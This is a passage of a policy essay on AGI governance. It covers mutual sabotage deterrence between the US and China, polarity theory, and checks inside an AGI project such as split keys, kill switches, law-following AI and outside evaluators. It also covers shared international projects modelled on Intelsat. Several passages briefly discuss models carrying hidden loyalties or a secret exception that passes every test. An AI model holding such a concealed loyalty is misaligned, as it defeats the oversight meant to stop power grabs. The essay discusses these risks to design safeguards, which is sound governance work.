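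The sabotage also has to work. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise that frontier AI depends on enormous data centres that are hard to hide, fragile chip supply chains, and companies with weak security. MIRI thinks attacks would only slow a project down. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and an AI developer can restart from a saved copy of its model. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never stopped them. RAND researcher Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

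A delay may be enough, however, if the attacker uses it to catch up or negotiate. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state gains little by stopping voluntarily, since it loses its AI programme either way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined state would have to spend money protecting its data centres, which would slow it down and warn others of its intentions. The threat of attack could therefore slow a race, but a state that expected to finish before the attacks became serious would still have reason to hurry.

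The states also need restraint, because a mistaken attack could start a war. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would search the other's programme for signs of danger. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence creates this risk, and that escalating in small steps gives the two sides time to talk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, those smaller steps will no longer be available and only missile strikes will remain.

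Wildeford is sceptical of the whole scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja report that he and Oscar Delaney doubted that either country could gain a decisive advantage, because the two countries were probably only months apart. This objection holds only if AI research doesn't speed up much.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* later broke the proposal into three steps. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. These are personal judgements, but they show how a plausible chain of events can still be unlikely overall.

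Critics of MAIM have proposed two replacements. MIRI would draw the red lines earlier, around chip factories and large concentrations of compute, which are easier to monitor than a model's abilities. This would prevent advanced AI development instead of deterring its last stage, and would delay some of its benefits. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other closely, stay roughly level in AI, and protect their data centres and societies against attack. He argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could win by striking first, while MAIM depends on both sides being able to do so.

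Mazarr's proposal to protect data centres conflicts directly with MAIM, which depends on rivals being able to damage them. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one country control. If he is right, protecting data centres removes a reason to attack early. If capability instead jumps within months, the same protection might convince a rival that it has to use missiles or accept defeat.

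### The study of polarity and war

Scholars debated how many great powers would be safest long before AI mattered. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz favours two, because each knows who its rival is and can respond by building up its own strength, without depending on allies who might desert it or drag it into war. Waltz thought two powers were prone to overreact to each other and several were prone to miscalculate, which he considered more dangerous. The contrast between the two world wars and the Cold War fits his view. But nuclear weapons arrived at the same time as bipolarity, so we can't tell from this history which of them kept the peace.

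Karl Deutsch and David Singer reach the opposite conclusion on theoretical grounds in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964). They argue that a state with one rival can devote all its attention to that rival, while a state in a group of five equals can give each of the others only a quarter. If fighting a war requires some minimum share of attention, more powers should mean fewer wars. Arms races should also be milder, because each state sees only part of another's build-up as a threat to itself. Deutsch and Singer expected even multipolar systems to break down in the long run, but thought two rigid blocs were much less stable.

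William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that the American lead after the Cold War was so large that no state would try to challenge it, which removed the rivalry for first place that had led to earlier great-power wars. Nuno Monteiro replied in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that a single power can still fight smaller ones. The United States was at war for 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War. In Monteiro's account, a weak state that defies the leading power has no other great power to protect it. It therefore has reason to arm itself, which gives the leader reason to attack first. A state that led the world in AI might similarly attack smaller countries' AI projects.

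*Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), by Wohlforth, Richard Little, Stuart Kaufman and colleagues, found no general tendency towards a balance of power, although many people expect rivals to unite against any state that becomes too strong. It compared eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years, mostly outside modern Europe, including the Assyrian and Roman empires and the Chinese states that Qin conquered. Threatened states often left others to resist the leading state, or failed to copy the methods that had made it strong. Leading states that could govern the territory they conquered kept growing.

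Eight cases can't give a probability for AI, and the study was about whether power becomes concentrated, not which arrangement has the fewest wars. Still, its findings make it risky to assume that China, Russia and Europe would automatically unite against an American lead. Fearon argues that anyone who blames a war on the number of powers has to show how that number created an information or commitment problem.

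### Speed, secrecy and software that can be copied

The rivals in Waltz's theory can see a threat grow and have time to respond. Factories, armies and alliances take years to build, but automated research might change the balance in months. Algorithms are also easier to hide than tanks, so a state may get less warning and have less confidence in the warning it gets. Faster change and easier concealment would make a bipolar AI world less stable than the Cold War.

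If China could steal a leading American model or train its own on the model's answers, it would expect to lose less power and have less reason to attack. Delaney lists this as a reason China might not resort to sabotage, although its shortage of compute could keep it behind even with the same model. Better American security would protect models from theft, but it could remove one of China's peaceful ways of catching up.

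ISS's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa, welcomes the small gap between the United States and China. It argues that nuclear weapons were used only when one country had them, and that parity later led to arms control. The argument rests on one historical case, and parity in AI could vanish much faster than parity in warheads. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report suggesting that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Whether the gap stays small probably matters more than its size today.

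### Three or four powers

Two powers form one pair that could go to war, three form three pairs, and four form six. If each pair has a 2% chance of war in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one war that year rises from 2% with two powers to 11% with four. Deutsch and Singer would reply that each pair is less dangerous when there are more powers, because each power's attention is divided. For four powers to be as safe as two, the risk for each pair would have to fall to about a third of a percent.

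Coalitions also let the balance of power change suddenly. Suppose three states have 40%, 35% and 25% of the world's AI-based military power, and a side's chance of winning equals its share. If the two weaker states are allied, the strongest has a 40% chance of beating them. If the smallest changes sides, the strongest state's chance of winning rises to 65%. By Powell's condition, ignoring how the allies would divide the gains, a 25-point shift is enough to provoke a war if fighting would destroy less than 20% of the value at stake. This shift requires no new data centres, so monitoring AI projects wouldn't reveal it in advance. But the smallest state can also keep the peace by joining whichever side is under threat.

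Sabotage becomes harder to predict when the leader has more rivals. Suppose stopping the leader is worth 14 to each of two rivals, but whoever does it suffers 16 from retaliation. Neither acts alone, although stopping the leader would be worth 28 to them together. The same problem kept many of the states in the historical study from resisting a rising power. But each extra rival adds to the risk that somebody misreads the evidence and attacks, as in the urn argument about AGI projects. The leader would also have more suspects after a covert attack and could retaliate against the wrong one.

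A third power can also discourage sabotage between the other two. If the United States and China destroyed each other's data centres, a country that had kept its own would gain on both. But an agreement among more powers takes more monitoring. If each state checks all the others, two states need two monitoring arrangements and four states need 12.

The third power may not be an AI leader. Russia has a large nuclear arsenal and a weak AI industry, so a balance between the United States and China would not reassure it. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a leading project, because it can't otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a country might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

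## Checks on power inside a single AGI project

If one project dominated AI, no rival would be strong enough to sabotage, fight or restrain it, so any limits on its leaders would have to be part of the project's own design. Davidson and Hadshar hadn't seen a convincing design for this, but people have proposed several partial ones.

There may be little time to agree on limits. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a US government that puts all AGI development into one project under its direct control. The president might be able to do this with existing powers under the Defense Production Act, so Congress might never vote on how the project is run. Those powers could be used to compel companies to accept government contracts and to control the materials that other developers need.

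### A project that only builds base models

In one design, a single project would pre-train models and do very little else. It could test them for catastrophic risks and do the post-training (the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant or agent) needed for those tests and for its own AI research agents. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, sell products and check that particular uses were safe.

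Such a project couldn't charge the world monopoly prices for AGI or spend the profits on lobbying. Western companies wouldn't race to scale up pre-training, since only the project could do that, but the race with China could continue.

But the project would still hold the weights of the best models, its own research agents and the chips to run them, so its leaders could break the rules and design weapons in secret. They could also put a hidden loyalty into a base model, and all the companies' products might inherit it. An army would then be no safer buying from five suppliers than from one. The companies might also race in post-training, which produced much of the improvement in reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. The government could limit that too, but it would then have to supervise every company as well as the project.

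### Selling and sharing what the project uses

Under Cotra's proposal, anyone could buy any model that an AI company used internally. Government agencies, journalists and competitors would find out what the company's models could do, and they could defend themselves with AI that was just as good.

A rule requiring an AI company to sell the models it uses internally would have to set a deadline. If capability doubled every month during an intelligence explosion, a company that released its models two months late would always be using systems four times as capable as those it sold. Buyers would also need enough chips to run the models at a useful scale. Some models, such as one that could design a pandemic virus, would be too dangerous to sell to everyone. The company could limit sales of those models to approved buyers, but whoever approved the buyers could exclude political opponents.

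Courts, legislatures and opposition parties would need a legal right to use the project's AI. A court could use it to check thousands of government decisions for illegal orders, and an opposition party could use it to detect surveillance or propaganda. They would also need their own share of compute. Their copy of the model would have to be one the executive couldn't alter, because otherwise a judge might be relying on a model that was secretly loyal to the president.

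A project can also publish the rules its models follow, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. If the rules forbid models to favour the project's leaders, outsiders can test for favouritism, and an employee who sees a model being trained to favour the leaders has clear evidence of a breach. The rules also have to cover models the project uses only internally, which outsiders can't test without special access.

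### Splitting control of the weights

A project can require several people to approve any change to a model. Software can enforce this, but an administrator might override it. Cryptography is harder to override. The project can encrypt the weights and split the key among several people, using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979.

Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The project picks a random number, say 3, and uses the line 7 + 3x. It gives each person one of the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can work out the line and find its value at x = 0, which is 7. One person has only one point, and lines through that point can have any value at x = 0, so that person learns nothing about the key. Real systems use enormous numbers, and curves instead of lines when recovering the key takes more than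 two people.

Suppose five people hold parts of a key, and each has an independent 10% chance of joining a plot. If one person's approval is enough, there is a 41% chance that somebody can misuse the model. The chance falls to 0.9% if three people must approve and 0.001% if all five must. But if each person also has a 10% chance of being absent or obstructive, a five-person rule blocks a legitimate change 41% of the time, and a three-person rule blocks one 0.9% of the time. These figures would be far too optimistic if the project's head had chosen all five people for their loyalty.

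Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes dividing control between states in a similar way. The founding members would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and their leaders would all have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. A kill switch lets its holder stop the AI but not use it, so giving more people access doesn't create more potential dictators.

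Encryption mainly protects stored copies of a model's weights. A chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and someone who controls the machine might copy them then. To prevent this, the project would need tamper-resistant chips or guards who answer to different authorities.

### AI that obeys the law before its owner

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose designing AI agents to obey human laws. They use "agents" to mean systems that do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts, so an agent could commit most crimes that a person can commit with a computer. The law can punish the agent's owner afterwards, but this won't deter someone who expects to control the courts by then. An agent that refuses an illegal order prevents the crime.

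O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, apply the idea to governments. They want officials to verify that AI agents will obey the law "even when instructed not to" before giving the agents government power. This would preserve some of the protection that democracies now get from soldiers and officials who refuse illegal orders.

Law-following AI agents would have legal duties but not the full rights of a person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) compares this status with existing legal forms, including one in Spain, and examines whether developers could build such agents. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) call these agents "a plausibly desirable form of AI technology" in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

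One difficulty is deciding who interprets the law. Suppose a president declares an emergency and orders AI police to detain opposition leaders. If the AI accepts the opinion of the president's lawyers, the law would not protect those leaders. If it relies on its own reading, millions of copies of one model would have the final say on what the law means, though nobody appointed the model to that role. The AI could follow the courts and refuse drastic or irreversible orders until they had ruled, but that would work only while the courts were independent and quick.

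A plotter could also change the law first. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933 let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, and an AI that obeyed every new statute would have obeyed those laws. Developers could tell AI to give constitutional protections priority over ordinary statutes, but people would have to agree on which protections count. The AI might also try to persuade people to repeal laws that constrained it. A narrow rule against killing, imprisoning opponents or cancelling elections would avoid many disputed cases and still block most coups.

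Outsiders would also need to verify the training, because a model might obey the law in every test and still contain a secret exception for one person. Whoever can retrain the model can also make it stop obeying the law, so Cotra wants companies to have internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to do this secretly. Splitting control of the weights could be one such measure.

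### Checks on leaders in practice

OpenAI's board had clear legal authority over the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and it didn't have to put investors first. On November 17, 2023, it fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of compute, offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him left the board.

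OpenAI's board could dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive but couldn't run the company without its staff and compute. If AI had done most of the research, the staff's threat to leave would have mattered less, and the board might have won. But if that AI had obeyed Altman, the directors would have had even less power. A project therefore has to settle in advance whose orders its AI follows when its leaders disagree, and build the answer into its systems.

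Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and were meant to elect a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. But the original design let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In a crisis like OpenAI's, shareholders who sided with management could have tried to use that clause.

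After the Second World War, the United States divided control of nuclear weapons by giving civilians physical custody of them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved nuclear work from the army to a civilian commission, whose members needed the Senate's approval. The commission held the bombs as well as the laboratories, and in 1948 President Truman refused to transfer the weapons to the military. In 1951, during the Korean War, he gave the air force nine bomb cores. By the end of the decade the armed forces held most of the arsenal.

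Presidents gave the military custody of nuclear weapons because they judged that it needed quick access, and no general had to break the law. A project that promised to keep its AI away from the army might face similar pressure in a crisis with China. In the 1960s the government added coded locks to many weapons, which gave civilians physical control again. But that control has never been divided among civilians, because a president can order a nuclear strike alone.

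### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators could warn the public if a project's leaders or AI systems were becoming dangerous. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, office space and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk teams have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

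OpenAI describes its November agreements with outside assessors as pilots. The published terms for METR at Anthropic and for two of OpenAI's assessors, Apollo Research and Transluce, differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk teams | Agreed areas, with pre-approved staff to talk to | Selected models, evaluations and records |
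| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can remove information in preset categories | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence; information from staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information; nothing about internal-only models |

Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a critic who points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge but welcomes them because OpenAI agreed to them voluntarily.

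The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most for power grabs, because someone plotting one would use those models. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people outside management will see them. Both organisations can also tell the public how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential to the pilot.

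METR has published a finding that was awkward for Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check all of METR's reasoning.

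A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the missing parts. White (2026), the head of Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused in a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the information could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. That deadline falls 36 days after METR published its assessment, and during an intelligence explosion the evidence would already be out of date by then.

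Anthropic can also choose who examines its models. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September the company declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. White's letter says Anthropic values its continuing work with Britain's AI Security Institute.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke all of METR's authority. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its government supervisor. Gyges adds that METR is too small and that its staff have close social ties to AI companies, which METR has disclosed. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with funding. A law that guaranteed evaluators' access would answer the main part of Gyges's objection.

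Even with guaranteed access, evaluators would still have to work out what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't make standard claims about safety that an auditor could prove wrong. Some checks against power grabs are simpler. An evaluator can find out who can retrain a model and whether the logs show unapproved training runs, though it has to trust that the logs are complete.

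### When a project is strong enough to ignore its checks

All these arrangements could fail if the project became more powerful than the people enforcing them. A court can fine a company only while the police will enforce the court's orders. Forethought suggests that the first AGI project might become a de facto world government in a large enough intelligence explosion. Nobody could then enforce a contract or a charter against it.

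The devices differ in what happens if the project's head simply refuses to comply:

| Device | What it depends on | If the project's head refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Building only base models | Policy | The project starts making its own products or weapons |
| Selling internal models | Policy | Sales stop, but any weights that outsiders already hold remain useful |
| Published rules for models | Policy | Training departs from the rules |
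| Outside evaluators | Policy | They lose access, which is itself a warning |
| A board or trust | Policy | It has to rely on courts, staff and suppliers |
| Law-following AI | Training, and control over retraining | The AI refuses illegal orders unless someone retrains it |
| Split keys | Physical control | Nobody can decrypt stored weights without the other keyholders |
| Kill switches | Physical control | Other holders can shut down the data centres |

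The policy devices are still useful before that point because they can expose a plot early enough for a government to intervene. Evaluators, for instance, could report that a chief executive was training a private model. But the devices become weaker as the project relies less on outside money, chips and staff.

Law-following AI differs from other checks because it gets stronger as the project does. If AI does all the work and refuses to help with a coup, a more capable workforce doesn't make the coup easier. The danger is that somebody trains the model wrongly or secretly replaces it. The best protection might be to combine law-following AI with split keys, so that nobody can retrain the model alone, and with evaluators who check that no other copy exists.

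Physical devices can fail too. A leader could arrest the keyholders, move a copy of the weights to a secret data centre or use the existing AI to train a new one. Shared kill switches also let one holder extort the others by threatening to shut down hospitals and factories that depend on the AI. For that reason, a government might refuse to give anyone else a switch, especially for AI that ran its defences. Foreign governments would be the hardest keyholders for a president to arrest or replace, but giving them keys would also give them some control over the project.

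## An AGI project shared by several states

Several governments could jointly own an AGI project and vote on what it builds, instead of only holding keys to another country's project. Supporters of a shared project hope to keep the safety advantages of a single leader, such as time to pause and fewer models to guard, without letting one government control the result. Each member would fear ending up powerless and so would have reason to insist on checks on the others.

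Proposals differ in who joins, what the members do together and whether anyone else may build AGI. A group of democracies could agree fairly quickly, but China would stay outside and have reason to race or attack. A project that included both the United States and China would end the most dangerous race, but each would have to trust the other with the technology it fears most. The Soviet Union rejected a comparable American scheme for atomic energy, the Baruch Plan of 1946. A project under the United Nations would have the broadest legitimacy, but one veto in the Security Council could paralyse it.

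States could limit their cooperation to safety research, which would spread good methods without changing who leads. If they trained models together, they would also jointly hold the weights, and they could go further and decide together who may use the models. But if outsiders were free to build AGI, the shared project would be one more competitor. It would have time to pause only if rivals were banned from building AGI or were very far behind.

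### MacAskill's plan

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a project led by the United States. The other founders would be Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with the United States, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply chain. Other countries, including China, could join later by buying shares. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

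Members would need the project's approval before using more than 10²⁷ calculations to train a model. To get it, they would have to let inspectors verify that the model couldn't meaningfully automate AI research. The project would therefore monopolise the capability that drives an intelligence explosion, while companies could still build many other kinds of AI. It would hire one or more existing companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for a lead long enough for the project to pause and resume development.

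Countries that stayed out but respected the training limit would be "in good standing". They could buy access to the project's models and trade in AI products, and the members would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share 10% of the equity, half of it divided equally and half by population. If 190 countries qualified, a country with 1% of their combined population would receive just under 0.08% of the equity. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

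The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 23% would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals, though only countries could vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. These decisions include which company builds the AI, when to deploy it and what limits to put on its aims, such as a ban on loyalty to one country or person.

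The nine founders would together hold 67%, just over two-thirds, so no outsider could block a major decision they all supported. The two-thirds rule might not restrain the United States much, however. Shares bought by companies would carry no votes, so if companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, enough to reach two-thirds alone. Only the rule about founders would then protect its allies, and the draft treaty attached to the plan includes only the two-thirds rule.

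MacAskill proposes safeguards in addition to voting. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States. The founders would share the kill switches and split the key to the weights, so that two-thirds of the founders would be needed to use the key. In case the United States refuses shared kill switches, he also mentions a milder version in which each founder could destroy only its own share of the chips.

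### Intelsat as a model

MacAskill took the structure from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that in the early 1960s the United States was losing the space race but led in communications satellites. The Kennedy administration wanted a quick success that would also win influence in developing countries. The telephone company AT&T planned its own system, but that would probably have served mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a global network with other nations. Two years later the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

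Each country's votes depended on its use of the system, which was at first estimated from its international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1%, and the rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. It could therefore block anything, but 14 kinds of important decision also needed a further 12.5% of the votes, so some Europeans had to agree. For some of these, such as budgets and launches, 8.5% was enough if the members were still deadlocked after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so with their support the United States could then go ahead without Europe.

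| | Intelsat's interim agreements (1964) | MacAskill's plan |
|---|---|---|
| American share | 60.1% of votes, never below 50.5% | 52% of equity |
| Important decisions | American votes plus 12.5%, or 8.5% for some after 60 days | Two-thirds of votes and six of the nine founders |
| Who does the work | Companies under contract to COMSAT | One or more AI companies under contract |
| Rivals | Members agree to a single global system | Members train the largest models only with approval |
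| When the interim terms end | 1973 | Five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner |

The allies accepted unequal terms partly because the United States promised to renegotiate and everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the US vote at 40% and ended COMSAT's management of the system. Competition from regional satellites and undersea cables later reduced Intelsat's importance, and its members privatised it in 2001.

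Intelsat shows that a country with a large lead may choose to share a strategic technology. The United States committed itself to sharing before consulting its allies, who were in no position to build a rival system. But sharing satellites did little to weaken it militarily, since armed forces ran their own classified ones. The Soviet Union's competing network, which opened in 1971, was also harmless, whereas a careless rival to a shared AGI project could cause the disaster that the project exists to prevent.

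The promise to renegotiate would also be worth less than it was with Intelsat, whose interim terms lasted more than eight years while the American lead in satellites was expected to fade. An intelligence explosion could instead widen the lead in AI. Five years after AGI, the allies might be bargaining with a country that no longer needed them, and the interim terms might never be replaced.

### A CERN for AI, or a ban on everyone else

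People often call a shared AI project a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory whose members pool money and scientists to build machines that none could easily afford alone. *CERN for AI*, a report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes that Europe build its own frontier models this way to catch up with the United States and China, strengthen its economy and security, and make AI trustworthy. CERN has the world's largest particle collider because colliders are expensive, and no law stops another country from building a larger one. In AI, private companies can already outspend most governments, so a similar laboratory would have no monopoly unless states also forbade competing projects.

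*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other training runs above a fixed size, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ calculations. Cloud-computing companies would enforce the limit, since they already track how much computing their customers use, and export controls would keep advanced chips from countries that refused to sign. *Taking control* (2023) includes the consortium in a wider policy programme with a global cap on compute.

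The consortium would put safety ahead of speed in building AI. It would begin with models about as capable as those of 2023, look for designs that people can understand and control, and build more capable models only after proving the current ones safe. If it couldn't prove that, it would stop and wait. It would work at a neutral site, such as Singapore, on systems cut off from the internet. Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries.

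MacAskill's limit is 1,000 times as high, partly because training runs have grown and partly because the project would try to stay ahead while others keep building less dangerous AI. A fixed cap on compute also becomes less effective as methods improve. Sytsma cites an estimate that software improves as fast as if compute doubled every six months. If that continues, a cap would have to fall by a factor of 64 in three years to block the same capability. The falling cap would gradually cover smaller companies and universities, which would be much harder to monitor than a few huge data centres. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that the limit would have to fall, and they leave aside whether governments would agree to it at all.

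### Owning shares instead of signing a treaty

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes spreading ownership internationally without creating an intergovernmental project. One or more companies, probably American, would develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares to people, pension funds and governments around the world, including rival powers. Foreign shareholders would have less reason to sabotage the company, and rich and influential American shareholders would resist any attempt by their government to seize it.

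Bostrom calculates that ownership of an AGI project would be less unequal if it matched worldwide share ownership than if the project were national. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, worldwide share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96, because it would exclude 95.8% of humanity.

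However, owning shares may not bring much control. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry one vote and others carry 1,000, and the company could reserve the 1,000-vote shares for its founders or "key parties". If it issued a million ordinary shares and 1,000 of the 1,000-vote shares, holders of the latter would receive 0.1% of the profits but cast half the votes. The American government could still forbid sales of the best models abroad. Bostrom thinks China might therefore keep its own AGI programme, even if it owned a large stake and trusted the United States to respect it.

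The proposal's main advantage is speed, because it uses existing company law. Bostrom calls it "basically the status quo" and isn't strongly committed to it. A treaty might suit other countries better in some ways. By default, the United States would collect most of the tax on an American company's profits, and China might be more willing to close its own projects in favour of an intergovernmental one than in favour of an American firm.

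### Would the United States join?

Allies could offer the United States money, researchers and priority access to chips. They could also threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips, close their markets or build an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European company that ended American dominance in airliners. These threats would be stronger than any Europe could make over satellites, because the United States depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for advanced chips.

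Suppose the United States has a 60% chance of building safe AGI first if it works alone, and a 90% chance if it joins with its allies and takes a 52% share of the prize. If the whole prize is worth 100 and the share is worth 52, joining has an expected value of 0.9 × 52 = 47, less than the 60 from working alone. But if the prize is so large that the share is worth 90, joining has an expected value of 81. Allies could also make joining the better choice by refusing to supply chipmaking equipment. If that cut the American chance of success alone to 40%, joining would be better even with the share worth only 52.

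These sums leave out the cost. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and an American share of 52% would mean paying at least $520 billion. In his view, a government that thought AI was only as important as electricity would care mainly about splitting this bill. A government that expected an intelligence explosion would accept a far greater cost and face more serious threats from its allies, so it would be more likely to agree to a shared project. But MacAskill thinks governments are more likely to hold the first view, and a government that expected an explosion would also be the most tempted to keep the result for itself.

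### Delay, leaks and seizure

Intelsat took two years to get from an American law to a signed agreement, even though the United States was in a hurry, the Europeans negotiated as a bloc and the allies had little power to hold out. Talks on a shared AGI project could be slower, because the allies have a stronger position in AI. In two years, companies a few months apart in AI development might each release several generations of models. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes limiting later delays by giving allies a say in only a few decisions, so that the project doesn't have to consult nine governments about daily work.

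A shared project could also be less secure. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, to keep the technology from spreading in a multilateral project, and that this alone could make one undesirable. If each of nine national teams had an independent 5% chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak would be 37%. Bostrom adds that some staff might have diplomatic protection. Hausenloy and colleagues would invite every country to join the ban but select researchers strictly. They cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that large projects can keep secrets, but it is a poor example because Soviet spies worked inside it. MacAskill's plan would require monitoring fewer people, because the hired companies would do the research. But if those companies were American, American staff would know how to rebuild the system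 without the allies.

A US president who wanted to seize the project would already have half of its data centres and probably most of its engineers. Split keys might not stop the president from copying the weights off running machines, and the kill switches would work only if the allies noticed in time. After a seizure, the allies would still have the other half of the data centres and their place in the chip supply chain, which is much more than they would have against a purely American project.

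Bostrom suggests a kill switch that no country could use alone, which would also prevent blackmail. For example, nine countries could regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which would shut down unless messages from at least four countries arrived. Any six countries could then stop the project by staying silent, but five couldn't.

Bostrom's own proposal relies more on property rights and on shareholders who would lose money if the government seized the company. He admits that an AGI company might be easier to nationalise than an arms manufacturer, because it would employ few people and the public might blame it for mass unemployment.

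### A coalition that nobody can balance

A shared project could restrain its members and still dominate other countries. Forethought thinks that, in a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build superintelligence might quickly automate more than 99% of the economy, disarm every other military without bloodshed and block others from space. If that project belonged to one country, the rest might get access to the model's weights by threatening war or cutting off essential equipment. Forethought's *Thoughts on AGI and world government* points out that a coalition would be harder to pressure, because it would have more military power, could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer countries outside.

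The nine founding countries in MacAskill's proposal have about 9% of the world's population. He calls the arrangement unjust to most people but thinks it may be the only feasible way to keep one country from making all the decisions. To make it more acceptable, the coalition would promise outsiders profits and respect for their sovereignty. Fearon's account of why states fight suggests that these promises would be hard to enforce, and China might not trust them. Powell's condition implies that China would have more reason to attack the coalition's project than an American one if the coalition's were more likely to succeed.

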